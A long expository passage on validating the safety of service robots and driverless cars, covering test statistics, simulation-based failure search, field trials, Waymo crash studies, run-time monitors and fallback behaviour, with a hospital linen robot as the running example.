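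Small trials also give only rough estimates of ordinary success rates. If the robot's arm puts the sheets away correctly in 45 of 50 trials, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. If the true rate were 78%, the arm would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding 45 or more times, and if it were 97%, about the same chance of succeeding 45 or fewer times. A second arm that succeeds 40 times has an interval of about 66% to 90%, so these trials do not establish which arm is better. Ten times as many trials at the same 90% success rate would narrow the first interval to about 87% to 92%.

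### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

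Deaths will occur, however, and estimating their rate takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Humans have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars' crash rate is no higher.

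Critics have corrected these figures without changing them much. The blog Driverless Future objects that a single crash can kill several people, so a measure of how often drivers fail should count fatal crashes instead of deaths. By the blog's figures, this would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects to estimates in the billions of miles because they rely on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This inaccuracy matters for a company with three fatal crashes to analyse, but the normal distribution works reasonably well for the 96 deaths in Kalra and Paddock's example, and their figure of 275 million miles does not depend on it.

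In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) questions the assumption of only 100 cars and calls the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released them, so the public would take the risk before the company could learn from those miles whether the release was a good decision.

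Aircraft engineers face a harder version of this problem because they aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for the most critical systems. Showing this by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish such rates. They also argued that running several separately written programs and taking a vote does not avoid the problem, because engineers would first have to show that the programs do not fail together, which needs just as much testing.

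Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a person's confidence should grow with experience. For someone with almost no other evidence, N trips without a failure give a chance of roughly

N / (N + M)

that the next M trips will also be free of failures. After a year without a bump, the linen robot would have only an even chance of a second such year.

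Designers usually have evidence besides testing, such as proofs, inspections and experience with similar machines. In the message that Jones was answering, Strigini says it is more realistic to take such evidence into account for cars too, since nobody would build one without precautions that give some confidence before it drives. But confidence after a period of safe driving then depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand, and he says strong claims remain hard to prove.

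### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble future use and that the robot stays the same. Strigini accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks support even when they hold is certainly too optimistic.

Suppose the linen robot completes 14,600 trips in a year without a bump. If the trips are independent, the chance of a bump is below about one in 4,900 per trip. But if the main danger is a floor polish that makes the corridor slippery for a whole day, all 40 trips on a given day share the same risk, and the year's record counts as only 365 observations. The hospital can then conclude only that fewer than about 0.8% of days are dangerous, which could still mean three days a year.

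The mix of situations matters just as much. If the hospital makes 9,500 trial trips at night and 500 by day, all without a bump, the total of 10,000 suggests a limit of one bump in 3,300 trips. For a robot that will work by day, only the 500 daytime trips are directly relevant, and they give a limit of one in 170. A trial of one robot also reveals little about how a fleet copes when all its robots need help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. Chur and colleagues surveyed 247 papers on robot testing and found none that explicitly dealt with load testing, which measures how a system performs as demand rises.

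After a software update, how much the earlier trips still count as evidence depends on what the update changed. A new tone for the robot's loudspeaker does not affect its brakes, so earlier trips still count as tests of braking. Waymo's cars had driven for years before the August 2025 release that led them to pass stopped school buses, but none of those miles had tested the new predictions in that release.

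A simple calculation shows how much a small doubt about an update can matter. Suppose long experience has convinced the designers that the robot hits someone on one trip in a million. They install an update and are 99% sure that it leaves this rate unchanged, but they allow a 1% chance that it raises the rate to one in 1,000. Their overall estimate becomes

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/91,000,

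which is eleven times worse than before. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so more experience with the old software would not help.

A modest amount of new testing can rule out an update that makes the robot much worse. After 3,000 trips without a collision on the new software, the probability of such an update falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the estimated collision rate improves to about one in 670,000 trips. Ruling out a smaller change, such as a rise to one collision in 100,000 trips, would take about 300,000 trips without a collision, and most companies will have released another update by then.

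### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trips overnight without endangering anyone, but most will be uneventful. Engineers therefore have a computer search for the trips in which something goes wrong.

Adaptive stress testing is one such method. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, where they looked for near-collisions between simulated aircraft. For the linen robot, the computer would choose every disturbance in the simulated corridor, including each visitor's next step and each error in the scanner's readings. Among all the sequences of disturbances a₁, a₂, …, a_T that end in a collision, it looks for the one with the largest value of

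log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_T),

where p(a) is the probability of each disturbance, given what has happened so far. This is the most likely way for the robot to hit someone. A collision that needs three events with a probability of one in ten each (one in 1,000 altogether) is more useful to the designers than one that needs a single event with a probability of one in 100,000. The search learns from earlier runs which disturbances bring the robot closer to a collision.

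Finding a failure does not show how often it will happen. Engineers can estimate that as well if they keep track of how much more common they have made the dangerous events. Suppose a child runs out in front of the linen robot in one encounter in 10,000. In the simulator, the engineers make it happen in half of all encounters, 5,000 times too often, and then count each resulting collision as 1/5,000 of a collision. If the robot hits the child 25 times in 1,000 simulated encounters, the estimated rate is

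25 / (1,000 × 5,000) = 5 per million encounters.

Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million encounters to produce 25 such collisions.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for cars in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained the simulated drivers around a car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these matter most. To make the training efficient, they removed from the data the long stretches in which nothing critical happens. They then drove a real car on test tracks while a computer added the simulated traffic to what the car perceived. They report that this evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than waiting for dangerous events to occur at their natural rate, and that it did not bias the estimate.

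At the upper figure, 8.8 billion miles would shrink to 88,000. But the estimate is accurate only if the probabilities behind it are. If children run out five times as often as the engineers assumed, the linen robot's real collision rate is five times the estimate. The method also cannot speed up the discovery of an event that nobody put into the simulator, such as a leg in a plaster cast above the scanner's plane.

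### A drone between two buildings

The doctoral thesis *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a search that starts from real flights. The search first reproduces a recorded flight in the simulator, then changes the scene to make it more dangerous.

In one experiment, a simulated drone flew safely round a single building-sized obstacle, staying at least 3.36 metres away. A program then added a second obstacle and kept moving it, giving higher scores to layouts that brought the drone closer to an obstacle. After about 37 layouts on average, it found some in which the drone hesitated and behaved erratically. Over repeated runs, the drone crashed 25% of the time and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle 84% of the time.

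Every run of a given test used the same drone software and layout, but only some runs ended in a crash. An engineer who ran such a test once would have a 75% chance of seeing no crash, and one who ran it five times would still have a 24% chance of seeing none. Engineers therefore have to repeat simulated tests as well as physical ones. Chur and colleagues also note that the same simulation can give different results on different computers.

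MazraehKhatiri then adapted the search for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants. The search generated 429 difficult tests for one experimental navigation program, which completed 40.3% of them. An improved program completed 71.2% of the same tests and 68.3% of new tests generated specifically for it.

These percentages are useful for comparing the two programs, but they do not predict how often ANYmal will complete a task in a factory. The search selected for hard tests, and there is no record of how much more common it made hard situations. A success rate may be low because the search was good at finding hard tests, or high because the search ended too early.

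### The gap between the simulator and the building

A simulator is a model, and its errors can hide real failures or produce false ones. Chur and colleagues list friction, worn parts, badly calibrated sensors, materials that bend and moving pedestrians among the things simulators reproduce poorly.

Engineers can bring a simulation closer to reality by adjusting it until it reproduces a real event. MazraehKhatiri started with the log of a real drone flight past a cargo container and used a program to change the size, position and angle of a simulated obstacle until the simulated path closely matched the recorded one. From one starting layout, a standard measure of the difference between the paths fell from 6.87 to 1.14 metres. The remaining difference was not much larger than the variation between identical runs of the simulator.

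But each run of the search settled on somewhat different obstacles, even though the paths were similar. Several simulated worlds could therefore account for the same flight, and a simulator that fits one flight may be wrong about the next. On a calm day, the drone might fly the same way round a short obstacle set at an angle and a long one set straight, but respond to them quite differently in a crosswind. Recordings from varied conditions would help rule out some of these worlds.

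The engineers who used the search at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, considered the gap manageable for navigation. A program that chooses a bad route round a pillar often does so in the simulator too. They worried more about perception, because the simulated sensors had too little noise and the simulated obstacles were too simple. One of the eight engineers surveyed reported later seeing only failures that the search had already produced. However, physical tests of the released software had revealed two new types of failure, which the team then had to reproduce in simulation. Simulation may be able to reproduce most failures once engineers know what to look for, even if it did not find them all first.

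### Deciding whether a run was correct

A test is only useful if somebody can tell whether the robot passed. Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding this the oracle problem. It is easy to solve for a program that adds numbers, but Chur and colleagues point out that a robot may have several correct responses to the same situation, and that it is often unclear whether its behaviour is correct, acceptable or incorrect.

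Suppose the linen robot follows a slow patient for 40 seconds instead of passing. A nurse might call this considerate, while the laundry manager might call it a fault. Engineers at ANYbotics faced a similar choice when the weaker navigation program ended 42.2% of its runs on the 429 generated tests with a safety stop, in which the robot halted to avoid hitting something. These runs fail a requirement to reach the goal but meet a requirement to avoid collisions.

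Engineers can instead check limits that every good run must respect. Chur and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot that must never exceed 0.8 metres per second. A computer can check this in a million simulated runs without anyone having to work out the best route to each table. A robot that never leaves the kitchen would pass this check too, so engineers also need liveness checks, which test whether the robot eventually does its task.

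Engineers can also compare two related runs, a technique called metamorphic testing. For example, adding a trolley to a corridor cannot make the shortest free route from the laundry to the ward any shorter. If a planner meant to find the shortest route returns a shorter one after the trolley is added, at least one of its answers is wrong, and engineers can tell this without knowing the correct length of either route. The method misses errors that affect both runs equally, such as a map on which every corridor is too short.

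### Ten months with a disinfection robot

Field tests use a real building instead of the simulator's assumptions about one. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) examines the tests of a wheeled robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps. The light can injure people, so the robot has to switch off its lamps when its cameras detect someone nearby. The researchers interviewed three of the robot's developers and analysed records from June 2020 to April 2021.

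The developers used two kinds of field test. In short exploratory sessions, they tried to make the robot fail in new ways, for example by giving it awkward routes, and often repaired faults on the spot. In endurance tests, which took up whole weeks, the robot worked for long periods on planned tasks. The developers tested how well the robot detected people first while it stood still, then while it turned or drove, and finally during a complete disinfection job.

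According to Ortega and colleagues, the exploratory sessions helped find faults caused by varied real surroundings, including unusual cases that the formal risk assessment could have missed. The developers also ran more test variations than they had written down in advance, because unexpected results suggested new ones. The robot had problems with navigation, unusual movements, perception, wheels, communication and other hardware. Most of the 16 formal incident reports concerned hardware problems, which a simulator that assumed perfect wheels would not have revealed.

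Engineers testing in the field still had to choose suitable conditions. All the specified tests of person detection took place in the same room, in natural light, with one person who was usually still. They would be weak evidence about a robot working at night in a ward where several people are walking around. Record-keeping was also a problem. Engineers matched logs to test reports by hand, and the researchers had to exclude 238 log files that they could not connect to any test. A hospital can count a trip towards its 30,000 only if someone knows which software the robot was running.

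Ortega and colleagues also found that a single pass or fail may not describe a run properly. The robot might follow its route perfectly but mistake a coat for a person and leave its lamps off in one corner. It would have passed on navigation and obeyed the safety rule throughout, but failed on disinfection.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Driverless taxis now provide the best evidence that it is possible to establish how safely a robot works in an unstructured place. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed all of Waymo's driving without a person at the wheel up to January 2025. The peer-reviewed study took crash data from the reports that Waymo must send to NHTSA and compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same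 areas.

Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in all three categories studied: crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo's rate of such collisions with injuries was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

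The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, so independent checks would be valuable. The human crash rates are also uncertain, because people do not report every crash to the police and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. That uncertainty could not explain the large difference at junctions, where Waymo's rate would still be 92% lower if the true human rate were half the estimate.

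Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly answered this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of drivers of recent car models. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The comparison still did not single out sober, professional drivers.

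The crash study covered too few miles to establish much about deaths. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers, 56.7 million miles would involve 0.6 deaths on average, so a record with no deaths would not have been surprising. The study also covered city streets, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, and spanned many successive versions of the software. Anyone who uses its results to predict the next version's crash rate is also assuming that Waymo will develop and check its software as well as before.

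A fleet can have a low crash rate and still have faults that nobody expected. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, or about 57 in 56.7 million miles. Chance could easily make the count 15 higher or lower. A new fault that causes one injury crash every 50 million miles would add about one crash, too few to detect from the total. Waymo's school-bus fault, which caused no known collisions, would not have shown up in the crash rate.

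The number of crashes could therefore stay low and steady while their causes changed from year to year. A steady number is enough for an insurer setting a premium for the whole fleet, but it is much less useful to a school district that wants to know whether the cars will stop for its buses tomorrow.

### When the evidence disagrees

Proofs, simulations and physical trials have different weaknesses, so engineers can use each to check the others. Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) did this with the table-leg robot, and call it corroboration in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. When two methods disagree, the team looks for the mistake, corrects it and repeats the checks, rather than accepting the more favourable result or going with the majority.

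The table gives some likely explanations for a disagreement about the linen robot.

| What the engineers find | Where the explanation may lie |
|---|---|
| The proof succeeds, but a simulated run breaks the rule | The simulator includes something that the proof's model omits, or the simulator has a bug |
| The proof fails, but no simulated run breaks the rule | The harmful sequence is too rare to have come up, or the model allows events that cannot happen |
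| The simulated robot succeeds, but the real one fails | The simulator omits something about the hardware, the people or the building |
| The simulated robot fails, but the real one succeeds | The simulator exaggerates a difficulty, or the real trials were too few to include it |

When test results seem to conflict with a model's prediction, engineers should check that the conflict is real before looking for an explanation. Suppose a model predicts that the robot's arm will succeed 95% of the time, and the arm succeeds in 45 of 50 physical trials, or 90%. An arm with a true success rate of 95% would do that badly or worse about one time in ten, so running more trials would be better than building a new model.

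A single counterexample disproves a claim that something never happens. If the real door closes on the robot even once while the hold signal is supposed to be on, the proof does not apply to that lift, however many simulated runs went well. A thousand successful physical trips would not rule out a sequence of events that the model checker had found, because the sequence may never have occurred on those trips. The engineers would do better to stage it deliberately, with an empty cabinet in the doorway in place of the robot.

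Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if they share an assumption. The linen robot's designers might prove that the door cannot close on it, run a million simulated trips without an accident and then have the technician test the real lift. If the model and the simulator both assume that the hold signal lasts as long as the robot needs it, the simulated trips do not test that assumption. The technician's 50 tests would not reveal the error either, because she held the signal for 10 seconds each time and the lift cancels it after 20.

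## Limits enforced while the robot runs

A run-time monitor is a program that works separately from the software that plans the robot's movements, and overrides that software when the robot is about to break a stated limit. A monitor on the linen robot could have watched the lift door while the robot crossed the threshold, and backed the robot out when the door began to move. Nobody would then have needed to know about the lift's 20-second timer. With a good monitor, designers don't have to predict everything the robot will do, as long as it stays within the limits.

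Enforcing limits while the robot runs is the best constructive response to the difficulty of predicting its behaviour, because it can work even if nobody can interpret the learned policy steering the robot. But the monitor has to detect in time that the robot is close to a limit, and the robot needs something safe to do instead.

### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, which combines two programs so that the whole system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois lecture slides that draw on Sha's, shows a complex subsystem that performs better, a simple and highly reliable one to fall back on, and a switch that checks for safety and chooses between them.

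On the linen robot, the complex subsystem might be a learned policy that steers through crowds, while the simple one only brakes in a straight line. The switch lets the policy drive as long as the robot could still stop in time. The stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the rate at which they slow it. The robot covers v·t during the delay. It then brakes for v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second term.

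Suppose new tyres let the robot brake at 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor, after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 0.30 metres during the delay and 0.56 metres while braking, for a total of 0.86 metres. If the switch applies the brakes whenever an object is less than 1.2 metres ahead, the robot stops about 34 centimetres short of any stationary object that the scan detects. The designers can prove this without knowing anything about the learned policy, and the proof still holds after they retrain it.

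These limits do have to account for the floor's grip. On a soapy floor that allows a deceleration of only 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.30 + 2.25 = 2.55 metres to stop. It would hit an object 1.2 metres ahead at nearly 1.2 metres per second, even though the switch and brakes had worked as intended.

The designers could assume the worst floor at all times and limit the robot to 1.0 metre per second. At that speed it needs exactly 1.2 metres to stop on the soapy floor, so the same switch would protect people there too. But a 400-metre trip would take 6 minutes 40 seconds instead of 4 minutes 27, which adds about an hour and a half to a day of 40 trips. The robot could instead test its grip by braking lightly now and then, but this would not detect a puddle three metres ahead.

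Other switches check further ahead. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one that Musau and colleagues built around a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The switch calculates which states the system could reach within a short time and passes control to a safety controller if any of them is potentially unsafe.

### Slowing down before the limit

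A robot that drives at full speed and then brakes hard may frighten patients even if it never touches them. Engineers can use a control barrier function to slow it gradually. Let h be the robot's safety margin, for example its distance from the nearest object ahead minus half a metre. The robot must always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the margin may shrink no faster than α times its present size. If it shrinks as fast as the rule allows, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A robot that starts with a positive margin and always obeys the condition therefore never comes within half a metre of the object.

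When the object stands still, the margin shrinks at the robot's speed, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second when the object is 2 metres away, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.1 at 0.6 metres. In each cycle, a small optimisation program picks the permitted command closest to the planner's, so the planner's commands pass through unchanged until the robot gets near something.

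The robot must also be able to brake hard enough to follow this rule. From top speed, it would have to decelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared, which is not possible on the soapy floor. Reducing α to a third would solve this, but the robot would then start to slow down 5 metres from every object. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, covers such limits on motors and brakes, and applies the method to problems such as a robot walking across stepping stones.

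Moving people cause a different difficulty. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) examines how well the method works when a system moves somewhat differently from its model. Suppose the linen robot's model treats everyone as standing still, and a patient shuffles towards it at 0.2 metres per second. If the robot can back away, the margin settles at 20 centimetres below zero, which leaves 30 centimetres between them. If there is a wall behind the robot, no command satisfies the condition, because the gap shrinks whatever the robot does.

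A monitor can also miss the same hazards as the software it supervises. If it calculates h from the same scanner that missed the patient's plastered leg, the result will show an ample margin and the monitor will let the robot drive on. A pressure strip around the cabinet that cuts the motors on contact would still work, but only after the robot had touched the leg.

### Recognising trouble

A computer can calculate a robot's stopping distance from three numbers, but no similar formula predicts whether the robot's arm is about to drop the sheets it is holding. Engineers therefore train monitors on data to recognise unfamiliar situations or failing attempts.

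Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, trained a monitor on simulations of a humanoid robot moving normally. Fifty times a second, the monitor compares the robot's measurements of its own body with expected values, allowing for how much each measurement usually varies. An error of 8 degrees is therefore more alarming in a knee that usually stays within about 2 degrees of its expected angle than in a joint that often varies by 8 degrees. The monitor raises an alarm if any one measurement, or the average over all of them, deviates well beyond the worst case in a short set of normal runs. The robot can then stop safely or fall in a controlled way.

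The researchers tested the monitor on a real robot in 63 runs that they made abnormal, for example by pushing the robot, changing its load or disturbing its motors. Together with a simple check for out-of-range values, the monitor caught 56 of these runs (89%) and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. With so few normal runs, the false-alarm rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 32%. In simulation, where the researchers held false alarms to 0.5% of runs, the monitor caught between 67% and 75% of abnormal runs, depending on the task. Munn and colleagues say that the monitor does not provide a formal safety guarantee.

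One false alarm in 15 runs would be a nuisance in a hospital. If one in 50 of the linen robot's trips goes wrong, a monitor with these rates would raise about 0.7 genuine alarms and 2.6 false ones in a day of 40 trips. Nearly four in five alarms would be false, and staff might stop taking them seriously.

A robot can also succeed in an unfamiliar situation or fail in a familiar one. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on a real robot arm, including one that measures how unfamiliar the camera images look. That monitor scored a moment from a failing run higher than one from a successful run only about 61% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

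Their own monitor uses the numbers inside the policy's network to estimate how much of the task remains. They trained it only on successful runs. If putting sheets on a shelf usually takes 40 seconds, half the task should remain after 20. If the monitor estimates that 80% remains, the robot is well behind and may be failing. The table shows how many failures this monitor and some others had caught by each stage of a simulated run, with thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of successful runs. The two SAFE monitors and Robometer, a much larger model that judges progress from video, learned from examples of both success and failure.

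| Monitor | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, judging each moment separately | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with a memory of earlier moments | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

All of them caught fewer than 40% of failures by the halfway point. On the real arm, Progress Probes did well on some tasks, such as moving an open bag of sweets, but did worse than guessing on pouring coffee beans. Each task had only 20 runs, so the results for individual tasks are rough.

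Using several monitors together catches more kinds of failure, but their false alarms add up. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own system, which has one detector for erratic movements and another for steady movements that do not advance the task. Two independent detectors that each raise false alarms on 5% of good runs would together do so on nearly 10%. Monitors also tend to take longer to detect a change when engineers don't know what kind to expect. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that, in tests of software that predicts how traffic will move, the average delay rose from 8.2 time steps to 12.4 when the detector had no information about the coming change.

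### When an alarm is worth having

An alarm helps only if the robot can still do something useful about it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this by saving the state of a simulated robot arm every few steps, returning to each saved state and trying different responses. They examined 66 failures of the policy OpenVLA-OFT. Only 14 of these included a moment from which the policy had roughly an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. A scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and backed off before trying again, raised the number of failures with such a moment to 33.

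In half of those 33 cases, the last such moment came by step 64 of 220. A simple monitor that detected lack of movement caught 88% of failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average. By then, the robot could often only stop and start again.

Needless stops also waste time. Suppose 10 of every 100 loads of sheets go wrong, and stopping each failed attempt early saves 2 minutes, or 20 minutes in all. If each false alarm takes up 10 minutes of a porter's time, two false alarms among the 90 good loads cancel the saving, so the monitor saves time only if its false-alarm rate is below about 2.2%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this in more detail for their two main test conditions and found that even a detector that recognised every failure at once would break even with false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, the movement monitor would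 break even at about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%.

The calculation counts only time and restarts, and every failure in it was an attempt that timed out. If each failed load instead brought down a shelf that took an hour to clear up, and the monitor could prevent that, the hospital could accept false alarms on two thirds of good loads. So a monitor that wastes too much time to be worth using on a robot that folds sheets may still be worth using on one that could injure someone.

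A monitor can also work well when it watches for known failures and the robot has a prepared response to them. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports that in 40 trials of a real packing task, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures with no false triggers, and the robot recovered from 13.

### Is stopping safe?

A robot usually stops when a monitor raises an alarm, and this is a good response for the linen robot in a wide corridor. But some of Waymo's driverless taxis held up traffic when they stopped during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

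A car can sensibly wait a few seconds at a dark junction, but after minutes it becomes an obstacle, possibly to a fire engine. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park so that they would not add to the congestion or block emergency vehicles. It then returned the cars to its depots in waves.

Pulling over is a much better fallback than stopping in the road, but it is harder. The car has to find a free space, check for cyclists and steer across a lane, which takes much of the complex software that a Simplex arrangement is supposed to work without. Designers can prove a good deal about a controller that only brakes, but proving that a controller can park safely on any street requires many more assumptions.

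A different problem with stopping arose on 15 June 2026, when DoorDash's delivery robot, Dot, entered a police operation over a possible weapons incident in Chandler, Arizona. Dot is about 5 feet tall, weighs 350 pounds and can travel at 20 miles per hour, according to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025). *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* reports that the robot did not respond to commands to turn round and continued towards the police perimeter. Nobody at the scene could operate it, so the police contacted DoorDash, which sent a technician to take it away in a truck (Geo News, 2026).

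According to the legal writer Moritz, DoorDash defended the robot by saying it had "behaved as designed — stopping and waiting safely while authorities managed the scene". This may well be true of what the robot did once inside, and a robot that drove off by itself during an armed operation might have caused more trouble. But the defence does not explain how the robot got there. It also assumes that the robot was safe because it was still, although a heavy machine inside a police perimeter can get in the way, and the officers who wanted it gone had no quick means of moving it. The robot may have met its specification, but the police needed it to stay out or to leave when told.

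Cutting power to a humanoid can itself injure someone. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds and can fall on people if they lose power. Makers told the newspaper they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. If an 80-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 630 joules, compared with 90 joules of kinetic energy for the same mass rolling at 1.5 metres per second.

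The German company Neura Robotics makes a humanoid of about this weight. Its founder says that if a knee joint fails, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Such a collapse is a controlled movement, so the designers have to show that it works with a broken joint. Other makers avoid the problem by putting the robot's arms on a heavy wheeled base, but then the robot can't climb stairs.

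### A standard for robots that can fall over

The International Organization for Standardization is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its proposal for the standard that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, and that the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around.

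ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the project was formally approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for about May 2028. ISO lists the document as a committee draft under review, so its requirements may still change.

The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It would not cover a humanoid carrying linen through a hospital or one in a home, although these are the places where a fall is most likely to hurt a patient or a child. ISO refers to other standards for such settings, including ISO 13482 for service robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

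### Calling for help

When stopping is not enough, the robot can request instructions from a person. A technician who needs ten seconds to understand the scene is too late to prevent a collision, but she can still help a robot that has already stopped somewhere it can wait.

Suppose the linen robot stops in the lift doorway because a child is in front of it. The lift will cancel the hold signal in 20 seconds. If the technician understands the scene after ten seconds, she has ten left to back the robot out. If she needs 25 seconds, or is busy with another robot, the door closes before she can move it. If the robot had stopped in a marked parking bay instead, even a ten-minute delay would hardly matter.

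A technician would probably understand the scene faster if the robot's alert also told her what had gone wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links activity inside a policy's network to ideas such as "gripper near bowl" and "gripper closing next". If "gripper closing next" is active without "gripper near bowl", the alert can report that the policy selected the closing action too early. This explanation shows the technician where to look, but it could mislead her if it is wrong.

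The number of staff a fleet needs depends on whether its robots need help at different times or all at once. Suppose a hospital has 20 linen robots, each of which calls for help 0.8 times a day, and each call takes 90 seconds to resolve. One technician can handle the 16 daily calls in 24 minutes. But if a fire alarm closes the corridor doors and stops all 20 robots at once, she reaches the last one after 28.5 minutes. To reach every robot within five minutes, the hospital would need five technicians, who would share only 24 minutes of calls on a normal day.

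Waymo's cars overloaded their human helpers in this way during the power cut. The company afterwards decided to let the cars cross dark junctions more decisively, which shortens the queue but also means fewer human checks.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman, who had warned about the heavy tail of surprises. He argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut the cars' connection to staff, so a fallback that relies on asking a person might fail across the whole fleet when most cars needed it.

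### What the designers can promise

The linen robot's designers could offer the hospital the following limits. Each depends on something outside the planning software and makes the robot less useful or more expensive to run.

| Promise | What it depends on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never drives faster than 1.0 metre per second | The speed sensor and motor controls work | About 90 minutes of extra driving a day |
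| At that speed, it stops before reaching anything that stands still in its path | The scanner detects the object at 1.2 metres, the delay is at most 0.2 seconds and the floor allows braking at 0.5 metres per second squared | It also stops for curtains and balloons |
| It never enters the operating-theatre corridor | It knows its position to within a metre, and its boundary is a metre outside the corridor | Longer routes to some wards |
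| If it cannot continue, it waits in a parking bay | It can still drive, and a free bay is within reach | Floor space in a crowded building |
| Somebody answers its call within five minutes | The connection works, and no more than 20 robots call at once | Five technicians on duty |

The table does not include "Never strike a person" because the designers can't guarantee it. They can keep the robot from driving into someone who stands still in full view of the scanner, but they can't stop a visitor from walking into the robot.

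Even reliable dependencies can fail. If what each of the five promises depends on fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, the hospital should expect at least one failure on about two days a year. Some of these failures have warning signs that the robot can monitor. For example, it could record its stopping distance each time it brakes, and signal that it needs new tyres when the distance starts to grow.

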